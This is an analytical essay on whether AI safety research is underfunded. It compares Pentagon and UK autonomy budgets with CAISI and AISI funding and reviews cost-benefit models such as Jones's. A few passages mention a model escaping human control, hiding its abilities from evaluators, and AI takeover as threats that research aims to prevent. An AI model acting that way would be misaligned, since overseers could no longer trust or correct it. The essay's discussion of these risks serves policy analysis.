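The two largest ratios also depend on money that Congress will probably not provide. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators already doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defence. If DAWG gets only the $1 billion in the House bill, its ratio to the CAISI request is 36 to 1. If it also gets the Senate's $3 billion, the ratio is 143 to 1. Either way, the 1,950 to 1 ratio would fall by more than 90% with no increase in safety research funding.

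### Which ratio is fairest

The 21 to 1 ratio between DAWG's and CAISI's funding has the advantage of using money that Congress actually provided, but it covers only a small part of the spending on each side. In 2026 DAWG was a small office, while the Pentagon as a whole requested $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and drone defences. CAISI's budget leaves out the safety research that the NSF, DARPA and IARPA fund.

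The fairest comparison is probably between the Pentagon's AI research and NIST's AI work, a ratio of 30 to 1, because both figures are requests for the same year and neither includes drones or buildings. The ratio of the Pentagon's AI research to safety research in the narrow sense is 79 to 1. If the NSF also spends $7 million to $20 million on such safety research, which is only a crude guess, that ratio falls to between 46 and 63 to 1.

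Even the 30 to 1 ratio is uncertain, because the NITRD figure for defence AI research in 2026 gives a ratio of only 11 to 1, though that figure may use a narrower definition. NIST's AI work equalled about 2% of the whole federal AI research request that year.

The United States spends more on military robotics than on AI safety research by every reasonable count. The choice of ratio matters more when someone uses the size of the gap as evidence of how badly the government has neglected safety.

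### A rougher comparison for Britain

Britain plans to spend an average of £1.25 billion a year on autonomous systems, 19 times the £66 million budget of the AI Security Institute. The extra £120 million that the government promised the institute in October would lower the ratio to 13 if it covers four years, or to 7 if it covers one.

The same comparison for the United States gives about 1,200 to 1, using the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 and CAISI's $11 million budget. The American sum for autonomy is about eight times the British one, and CAISI has an eighth of the British institute's budget, so the two differences contribute equally to the gap between the countries' ratios.

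Both comparisons set spending on machines against spending on research. Comparing research with research would be better, but Britain doesn't publish a figure for military AI research. UK Defence Innovation will get an average of £400 million a year, six times the institute's budget, but not all of that is for AI, and other parts of the ministry fund AI research too.

### From a ratio to a priority

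In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Knight Lee tries to show policymakers that their priorities are wrong by comparing about $800 billion a year for the US military with $0.1 billion for AI safety. Lee argues that anyone who accepts this 8,000-fold difference must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk.

Lee compares one government's military budget with safety funding from all sources worldwide, for which the $0.1 billion is the low end of an estimate. Newer figures can make the ratio much larger or much smaller. The $1,009 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon for 2026 is about 92,000 times CAISI's budget and 18,000 times NIST's AI budget, but about 2,000 times what foundations gave to AI safety in 2025.

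Lee then converts the factor of 8,000 into a probability. If the military threats to the United States are together no worse than an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a risk 8,000 times smaller is a 0.001% chance. In a forecasting tournament that Lee cites, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%.

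A policymaker can disagree with these forecasters, but Lee points out that holding out for 0.001% takes extreme confidence. If there is even a 0.05% chance that the policymaker would study the question and come to accept a 2% risk, that possibility alone contributes

0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

The policymaker would have to be at least 99.95% sure of never coming round.

This part of the argument is sound and doesn't depend much on the 8% figure, for which Lee gives no source. Even if the military risk were an absurd 80%, the implied AI risk would be 0.01%, still far below the forecasts.

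The step from risks to budgets is much weaker. It relies on an assumption in a footnote that spending 10% more on each would reduce both risks by a similar percentage. Ten percent is $80 billion for the military budget and $10 million for safety research. Lee is therefore assuming that $10 million of safety research would cut AI risk by as large a percentage as $80 billion of military spending would cut military risk, which is very hard to believe.

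But the conclusion can survive a much less generous assumption. The benefit of an extra dollar is roughly

e × R / x

where x is current spending, R is the remaining risk, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Take R as 8% for military threats and 5% for AI, and assume that 10% more military spending would remove a full 10% of the military risk, which is generous to the armed forces. An extra $10 million for them then lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. An extra $10 million for safety research would be the better buy if it lowered the chance by more than that.

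Lee's footnote also describes a lopsided case, in which 10% more safety money reduces AI risk by only 0.1%. In that case the $10 million would still lower the chance by 50 in a million. Nobody has measured these effects, so cost-benefit models have to assume them. Still, the calculation shows that the argument depends on what the next few million dollars of research would achieve, which the ratio of 8,000 doesn't measure.

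One reader of the letter objected that governments know how to buy military strength, by getting more of what they have and developing better versions, but that nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Lee replied that if a country learned that its enemies' drone swarms could destroy its tanks and ships, and its experts disagreed about every possible defence, it wouldn't cut its military budget a hundredfold. The reader answered that only concrete plans can be turned into a budget. Lee then suggested spending on, among other things, better security at AI companies, research grants, and a reserve to compensate people and businesses if a government ever had to shut AI down suddenly.

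I think the reader is right about large budgets and Lee is right about small ones. When nobody knows what works, it makes sense to pay many groups to try different things. That justifies exploratory grants, which are cheap, but not a budget close to military spending.

Another reader worried that more government money would mainly speed up AI. Lee answered that companies already spend $200 billion or more a year on making AI more capable, so an extra $1 billion for both safety and capabilities would multiply safety funding several times and increase capabilities funding by at most 0.5%. This argument is reasonable if safety money pays only for safety, which the commercial success of RLHF gives some reason to doubt.

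The same reader noted that, in a democracy, the budgets can differ 8,000-fold without anyone believing that the two risks differ that much. Military spending brings jobs to voters, and each year's budget starts from the last one. Lee agreed that the letter probably wouldn't persuade politicians with such motives. These pressures could produce the ratio without anyone judging AI to be safe, but that doesn't show that the ratio is sensible.

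### What the military money is for

Ships and drones cost more than research, so the ratio between two budgets doesn't show how much more important legislators think one is than the other. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's 2027 defence bill includes $1.9 billion in additional funding for a second destroyer, enough to run CAISI, which tests AI, at its requested budget for 68 years.

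The solution is to compare research with research, but the Pentagon's research budget covers much besides research. The Senate bill has $285.6 billion for buying weapons and $203 billion for research, development and testing. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development money in 2022. Most of the rest went to building prototypes and improving particular systems, so using the whole $203 billion would still mean comparing weapons with research. The 30 to 1 and 79 to 1 ratios avoid most of this problem, so meeting the objection reduces the gap from thousands to one to tens to one but doesn't close it.

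The defence budget also has to address threats unrelated to AI. In its explanatory statement, the Senate committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and warns that military operations in 2026 showed that munitions stocks were low. Lee replies that fear of foreign invasion has declined over the last century while budgets have stayed the same. This argument is unconvincing in a year when the United States has been at war with Iran. The committee also notes that its bill amounts to 3.22% of GDP, substantially less than the Cold War average.

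These threats justify a large defence budget, but not every item in it. Doubling the CAISI request would take $28 million, about 0.003% of the Senate's defence bill, and it is hard to argue that deterring China depends on that money.

The armed forces also need reliable AI and fund some of the research. Widder and colleagues describe a 2021 DARPA call for proposals on helping vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers didn't predict. A 2022 call sought more trustworthy combinations of machine learning and logical reasoning, because soldiers won't adopt autonomous systems they can't trust. Civilian developers have the same problems and could use some of the results.

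Counting Pentagon-funded safety research as safety spending could change the fairest ratio more than any other correction. If 10% of the Pentagon's $2.2 billion paid for safety research that outsiders could use, the ratio would fall from 30 to about 7. But the 2022 call lists faster missions and less mental effort for soldiers among the benefits of autonomy, so probably only part of such research would qualify.

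### Where a cut in drone money would go

The budget process makes it difficult for Congress to pay for safety research by cutting drones, although people who compare the two often imply that it could. CAISI gets its money from the commerce, justice and science bill, for which the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends $81 billion. Drones are in the defence bill, so money that a committee cuts from them will usually go to something else in defence.

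The Pentagon's own plans follow this pattern, since the cuts to conventional weapons that Smith reported were meant to save the drones.

CAISI competes for funding with the other items in its own appropriations bill, such as weather satellites, federal law enforcement, space exploration and preparations for the 2030 census. Its $28 million request is 0.03% of that bill, so Congress could double it by cutting the other items very slightly, without cutting the drone budget.

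Congress is still responsible for the overall balance, because it also decides how much each bill gets. If it cared more about science, it could give the science bill more and the defence bill less. But that would be a decision about defence and science as a whole, and CAISI would still have to compete for the extra money.

### Military competition and AI risk

Military AI and AI safety may not be separate purchases, although the comparison so far has treated them that way. Chaudhry gives two reasons for people who work on AI policy to pay attention to the Pentagon: military projects could produce dangerous capabilities, and the American stance on military AI probably influences what China's leaders and armed forces do more than any other single factor.

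If that is right, some military spending increases the risk that safety research is meant to reduce. For example, if the United States announces a large autonomous weapons programme and China responds by deploying its own systems with less testing, the American programme has created more work for safety researchers. In that case, the ratio understates the problem.

The evidence for this is thin. Chaudhry's talk lasted about five minutes and didn't test the claim. Widder and colleagues quote the Pentagon as saying in a 2020 call that "the world finds itself in a race" to develop AI, whether or not having it brings power. This shows that officials think in terms of a race, but not how much their spending changes what China does. China might have built the same weapons anyway, in which case American restraint would have achieved little.

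The $46 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI computing is more relevant to this argument than the drones that get most of the attention, because it could advance the most capable AI models, while spending on motors and explosives for cheap drones does not.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers to study

Military money could also affect safety research by changing what scientists work on. Widder and colleagues studied this through the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from late 2007 to late 2023. Of the 46,175 calls they collected from a government website, 9,292 came from the Defense Department, and the researchers kept the 7,187 documents that were PDFs. They used search tools and software that groups texts by topic to decide which ones to read closely.

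They were especially interested in basic research, which is supposed to have no particular application. Many scientists find it more acceptable to take military money for this work than for weapons. But the calls often steer it towards military uses. A 2024 fellowship invited "blue sky" ideas, then required them to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army programme for historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser-based remote sensing could help aim artillery.

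One of the clearest changes is in the fellowship's neuroscience topic. In 2016 it included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later years the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems, and the Pentagon also wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI.

Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument in funding calls, which they call "one small problem". The funder praises an existing method, points out something it can't yet do, and offers money to fix that. For example, in a 2021 call, the funder praised the success of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. The money thus keeps drawing researchers towards work on the conditions that armies face.

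Some of the calls are as much about surveillance as military AI. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera that could recognise actions (such as a person leaving a building), learn what was normal for a place, and send an alert when something unusual happened. A police force could use the same camera on a city street.

The study is good evidence of what the Pentagon asks for but weaker evidence of what it gets, because it covers calls for grant applications, not the grants that followed. A scientist can add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the work they had already planned. Widder and colleagues chose documents to illustrate their argument and don't claim to have surveyed the whole collection. They also stress that the Pentagon and academics influence each other, since methods tend to appear in the calls soon after they become popular among academics.

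The influence could still be strong at universities that depend on the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon, a leading university for AI, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. The study can't show whether those researchers would otherwise have worked on AI safety. Many might have worked on commercial AI instead.

### Does defence research crowd out civilian research?

American history doesn't show Congress regularly cutting civilian research to pay for defence research. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) found that when the government reduced its deficits in recent decades, defence research took most of the cuts. Civilian research was mostly spared and sometimes got more money.

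In 2024 and 2025, however, government research budgets shrank and shifted from energy and the environment towards defence, according to OECD statistics summarised by НРАТ, Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total US federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion in the title is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe. These reports show funding shifting from civilian research to defence, but they don't prove that defence spending caused the civilian cuts. An administration that wanted smaller civilian agencies might have cut them anyway.

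Economists have mostly studied a different question, which is whether government research leads companies to do more or less research of their own. It seems to lead them to do more. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence research budgets to study OECD countries and French companies, and found that public money increased private research. Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò, in *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, found a similar effect in the EU, but it took years to appear and peaked around the ninth year. They modelled an increase worth 1% of GDP, far more than countries now spend on defence research, and their data don't include the United States.

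The American evidence is less favourable to defence. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines what happened to the economy after large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. Companies did more research after increases in either defence or civilian funding, but after defence increases the extra research later disappeared. Civilian research had an estimated return of 140% to 210%, while the results for defence were too imprecise to support any conclusion. One possible reason is secrecy, and another is that defence increases went mainly to development instead of basic research.

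None of these studies measured AI safety research. Even if Pentagon money leads companies to do more AI research, most of the extra research will probably go into more capable products, so safety won't necessarily benefit.

Cutting military research also doesn't necessarily free scientists for better work. By the mid-1970s, the Pentagon had cut its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that this reduced the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs and the amount of research. Young scientists with Pentagon funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Civilian agencies evidently didn't make up the loss. A similar cut to military AI research today could leave fewer academics to work on safety, unless another funder stepped in.

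Competition for staff is the most direct way that military research could hurt safety research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* presents evidence that government research money partly goes into higher pay, especially for specialists in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The supply of trained scientists is limited, so extra money raises their wages before it produces more research. The same could happen in AI, where a safety group may have to match what a military contractor offers. But the Pentagon's $2.2 billion for AI research is small compared with the hundreds of billions that companies spend on AI, so AI companies are much more likely than military contractors to be outbidding safety groups for researchers.

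## How much safety research would be enough

Safety research is underfunded if one more dollar spent on it would bring more than a dollar of benefit. The expression e × R / x, which ranked military and safety spending above, needs only one addition to test this. As before, x is current spending, R is the remaining risk, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If V is the value in dollars of avoiding the catastrophe, safety research is underfunded when

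e × R × V / x > 1

Estimates of V usually start from the value of a statistical life, the benefit of about $10 million that US agencies assign to preventing one death when they write safety rules. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $10 billion research programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about three in a million.

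If the programme lowers the chance by five in a million, the benefit is $17 billion and Congress should fund it. If the research works only half as well, the benefit is $8.5 billion and Congress should not. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so people who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether safety research is underfunded.

### Jones's cost-benefit model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk from AI was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question.

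A person whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger arrives within the next ten to twenty years, spreading the payment over that period would take 5–10% of income a year.

But $100,000 is the price of removing the risk completely, and research may remove little of it. Jones's short calculation therefore includes e:

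0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

The first number is e, the second is the risk, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for e but gives no data to support it.

The fuller model covers a dangerous period, ten years in the baseline, during which people choose how much of their income to spend on reducing the risk. They care only about their own lives. If they spend x, the risk is

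δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending (1%), φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove (half), and α controls how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
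|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective research doesn't always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP on research removes 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

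Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

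The best amount to spend on safety research can fall to zero when one assumption changes. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that fifth, the best amount in the model is 5.9% of GDP. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of that fifth, even the first dollar returns just 70 cents, so the best amount is zero.

### A problem with the units

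Jones's headline percentages look too high even on the paper's own assumptions. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk in the baseline is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year over ten years. Yet optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, or more than one and a half years of GDP over the decade, to remove two-thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be that the equation counts the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting the cost of all ten years greatly changes the baseline answer. At a 1% risk, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. At a 5% risk, the lower of the two survey medians, the first dollar returns about $2.10 and the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year. The short calculation then gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or roughly $50 billion.

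Jones has also given figures below the model's average. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was easy to justify. Gilson (2026) quotes a less precise claim: "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

That claim can still hold after the correction, because the model is a poor guide to small budgets. Its curve makes the first billion dollars hardly more useful than the hundredth billion. On the baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by only 1.2 in a million, but the reduction needs to be about three in a million. Real funders can pick the most promising projects first, so their first $10 billion could easily do two or three times as well as the curve implies. It is much harder to believe that a programme costing 15% of GDP would beat the curve by that much.

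### Two other calculations

Growiec and Prettner get an even larger number. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But they compare a future with risky AI to one in which a good outcome is certain, so their 10% is the value of complete safety, which no research programme can guarantee.

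A 2026 extension of Jones's model includes an argument meant to persuade people who reject effective altruism's moral views: governments already give up some income to save strangers abroad, through foreign aid, so they should also value protecting those strangers from an AI catastrophe. Using the part of aid that goes to saving lives to measure how much governments care about strangers raises the short calculation's 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

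The appeal to consistency is a good one because nobody has to adopt new values to accept it. But it ties the answer to aid budgets, which have been shrinking. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on dividing humanitarian aid, cites preliminary OECD figures showing that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to 0.26% of their national income. Under the extension, cutting aid reveals that a government cares less about strangers, so the best safety budget falls too. The extension also starts from the 1.8%, so it has the same problem with units.

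### Why nobody pays for the whole benefit

Jones models a country as one person who pays for safety and receives the benefit. In practice, the benefit of safety research spreads across the world, so whoever pays for it receives only part of that benefit.

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its share of the benefit is $20 million. Even India, which has the largest population, would get less than $100 million. No country would fund the project alone, although the world would get back five times the cost. Economists call such a project a public good, and they expect countries to spend too little on it because each hopes another will pay.

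Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, looks at how countries handle the similar danger of asteroids. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of the world's asteroid defence. Chevalier estimates that American spending of about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That is a cost of about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies. If the government were willing to pay $7.5 million per life, it would probably have spent more.

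Public opposition doesn't explain the low spending. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Spending may instead be low because people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or because they regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Both explanations would apply to AI, where free riding could be worse because a country that ignores safety may also profit from developing AI faster.

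Governments may not spend the right amount on asteroids. Free riding also doesn't excuse low American spending, because Jones counts only the benefit to Americans. If that benefit alone exceeds the cost, the United States should pay even if no other country does.

Companies receive an even smaller part of the benefit, but they don't neglect all safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes safety work that improves a product from research on catastrophic risks. Customers avoid a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, so competition pushes companies to fix it. A company that studies how a future model might escape human control gets little in return from customers. The paper's evidence that companies neglect such research includes reports that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous abilities before launching products, which is only indirect evidence about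 research budgets.

Competition can also move money from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between reaching human-level AI first and making it safe. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts more into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects such AI to leave it worse off. According to Gilson, Jones compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that slows down alone gives up its lead without removing the danger. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

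Donors face a milder version of the problem. According to the grant platform Lightcone Commons, early investors in a company get more shares for their money, but a donor does best by waiting for others to pay first. The platform tries to fix this by splitting a project's cost among all the donors who want it, in proportion to how much each gives in that round.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a high risk of extinction can weaken the motive to reduce it, because people who expect extinction put less value on investments that pay off late. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away has a 61% chance of reaching anyone. At 5% a year, that falls to 8%. The effect is weaker for research that pays off within a few years, which much AI safety research is meant to do.

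### What a small budget says about the next dollar

In the formula, x is in the denominator. If two problems have the same risk and the same e, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million, the next dollar does ten times as much good on the first. The practical basis for this neglectedness argument is that the first researchers in a field can work on the easiest important problems, while later ones have to take what is left.

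The argument fails if spending is low for a good reason. Governments spend almost nothing on perpetual-motion machines, but the next dollar would achieve nothing, because e is zero. It can also fail when research has large fixed costs. A laboratory that needs $50 million of computing for one decisive experiment gets little from its first million.

The result also depends on whose spending is counted as x. Using CAISI's $11 million instead of the more than $500 million that foundations gave in 2025 makes the next dollar look about 46 times as valuable. And x has been growing. The four main funds gave about $115 million in 2022, so if the risk and e had stayed the same, an extra dollar in 2025 would have done less than a quarter as much good as one in 2022. But AI systems have become far more capable since then, which probably raised the risk and certainly gave researchers more to study. Safety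 research is less neglected than it was, but these figures can't show that it has enough funding.

Current safety funding may not last, either. Many large donors hold their wealth in AI, so funding would fall if AI companies lost much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Stan makes the related point that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

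### A third of the research budget

A fixed target, such as the one-third share that Bengio and colleagues called for in *Science* in 2024, can be set without estimating e, R or V. The one-third figure appears to be a judgement about priorities, since it does not come from a cost-benefit calculation.

Unlike a fixed sum, a share grows when a company spends more on capabilities, so the company can't outgrow its promise as OpenAI could with its pledge of computing power. A share is also easier to check than a claim about marginal benefit. But the best amount of safety research may not rise in step with the industry. If companies doubled their capability budgets to buy the same chips at twice the price, the target would also double.

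ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, tries to derive a similar target from another industry. Nuclear plants often spend 20–30% of their construction costs on safety, so ptd proposes that AI companies devote 25% of their computing to it once models reach a certain level of ability. The comparison is weak, because a nuclear builder buys equipment that engineers already know will work, such as containment walls and backup cooling. AI companies would be paying to find out what works. ptd also thinks that 25% is obviously not enough and chose it as something companies might accept.

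No company or government is known to have met the one-third target. The best recent figure for a company is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It covers one week, 13 to 20 July, and Anthropic would have to raise the 6% share more than fivefold to reach a third. The figure measures only computing, and safety could have a larger share of the staff. Anthropic also decided for itself what to count as safety. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more useful. In the US government, all of NIST's AI work equals about 2% of the request for AI research.

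### Too few researchers to spend it

Critics of large targets doubt that the field could spend that much. If companies spend $200 billion a year on making AI more capable, they would have to spend another $100 billion on safety research for it to make up a third of the total. The high estimate of company spending above was based on 900 safety researchers at the three leading companies, at $3 million each including computing. At that rate, $100 billion would pay for about 33,000 researchers.

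Grant rounds give some evidence about smaller sums. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that Britain's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round, invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded 60. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that more than 300 applicants competed for 20 grants of up to £200,000 in a separate programme on protecting infrastructure and other systems that use AI. Both programmes funded fewer than one application in twelve.

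The 41 Alignment Project proposals that reached the second stage and failed are better evidence that good work went unfunded than a low success rate is, because anyone can send in a weak proposal. Reviewers had already judged these 41 promising on relevance, feasibility and the quality of the team. The programme's £27 million comes to at most £450,000 for each of the 60 winners, so funding the other 41 at the same rate would have cost up to about £18 million. Some of them probably failed for good reasons, and some may have found money elsewhere. The round is decent evidence that one funder could have spent several million pounds more on work close to its own standard, but it isn't evidence about whether the field could spend billions.

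AI safety research may lack experienced supervisors and good judges of research more than it lacks willing people. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes applying for AI safety positions for several months, mostly without success. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the grant figures. Lightcone Commons says that few signs reliably separate good grants from bad ones, that applicants have strong reasons to oversell themselves, and that the average charitable grant application takes more than six months.

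Researchers also disagree about which past work deserved its funding. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and grants reward unambitious projects. Another researcher replied that research into models' inner mechanisms, one of the field's most popular ambitious projects, had probably harmed AI safety overall by drawing people away from better work. If that is right, more funding could have increased the harm by drawing even more people away.

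The best reply is that these limits apply to how fast the budget can grow, and that money can ease them. Funders can pay for training, salaries competitive with those at AI companies, more people to assess grants, and computing for existing teams. AI systems may also take over some of the research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work already used about 12% of its research computing in the same week of July.

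Waiting until the field is ready is also risky, because money that arrives after dangerous systems do can't help much. Some earlier estimates had donors spending just over 1% of their money a year. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* warns that spending at that rate could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule, and argues for spending more now.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

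Some safety research also makes AI more capable, as RLHF did, and this can reverse the result of the test at the start. Suppose a $10 billion programme lowers the chance of extinction by five in a million through better oversight, but raises it by three in a million by making powerful AI arrive sooner. The net reduction of two in a million is worth only $6.8 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

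A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper, expects that spending $100 billion a year on safety would risk doing more harm than good. The commenter points out that many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

It is hard to write rules that separate safety research from capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They note that the simplest definition companies couldn't evade would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They propose a narrower definition that exempts some safety research, but they would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than let companies relabel capability work as safety research. If even the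 exemption for narrow safety work proved too hard to police, they would consider dropping it.

Funders can reduce the problem by choosing work that customers wouldn't pay for. Testing whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators does little for sales, and neither does studying how to contain a model that its developers don't trust. Companies have the least reason to fund this work themselves, so outside money is also less likely to replace money they would have spent anyway. The harmful side effects of spending $100 billion are a reason not to spend it all at once, but they are a poor reason to turn down a $500,000 grant for this kind of project.

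### Disagreement about the risk

Sceptics think R is so small that the rest of the formula hardly matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, challenges leading arguments that AI threatens human survival, and notes that such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones's work and similar models for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them.

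Even a low risk of extinction can justify a modest safety budget. If the risk is 0.1%, a tenth of Jones's baseline, a $10 billion programme has to remove 0.3% of that risk to pay for itself. If the risk is one in a million, even removing all of it wouldn't be worth $10 billion to the United States. A sceptic therefore has to be very confident that the risk is tiny to reject all safety research, but moderate doubt is enough to reject spending several per cent of GDP. Research can also help settle the disagreement, since tests of how models behave give evidence about the size of the risk.

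A different objection is that, even if the risk is real, the money might do more good elsewhere. Another reader of the forum post notes that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. At that price, $10 billion would save two million lives. To save as many in expectation among the world's eight billion people, safety research would have to lower the chance of extinction by 250 in a million instead of three.

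Each threshold is correct for a different decision. The threshold of three in a million applies to a government that would otherwise leave the money with its own taxpayers, and 250 in a million applies to a donor who would otherwise give it to the best health charities. The higher threshold is probably too strict for a sum as large as $10 billion, because those charities couldn't keep saving lives at $5,000 each. It also ignores future generations. Still, a donor can reasonably give their own money to malaria nets while thinking that governments should spend more on AI safety.

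### Regulation or delay instead of research

If companies build dangerous systems faster than researchers can make them safe, slowing the companies may achieve more than funding the researchers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and shift much of it from capability research to customers and safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

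Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the choice between research and delay. In the model's starting case, a company gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Rules that also slow capability research lower the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

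The apparently strong support for research over delay depends on the size of the sacrifice and on how much computing customers get. Gan's main case limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period. Slowing capability research becomes the better source of extra safety computing if that limit is higher, or if capability research takes more than about 64% of the computing. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs are for uses other than serving paying customers, which Gan treats as enough to favour slowing capability research. The model's risk figures come from forecasters' judgements, so the 24-point fall is an illustration of how the model works, not a forecast.

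Delay and research also make each other more useful. An extra year achieves little if nobody uses it to make AI safer, and research helps more if it finishes before the systems it is meant for. Research can make a pause easier to agree on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival companies whose products become dangerous once they get ahead of what safety research can handle. The companies are more willing to pause when safety research advances quickly, since the wait is shorter. But if both are already far beyond the safe level, they keep racing, and this can happen even when safety research advances very quickly.

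Laws and treaties cost governments little compared with research programmes, though they can cost companies and customers a lot. For a government that could realistically pass a strong law, an extra dollar may do more good spent on inspectors than on another research grant. But inspectors would need reliable ways to tell whether a model is dangerous, and developing those is safety research.
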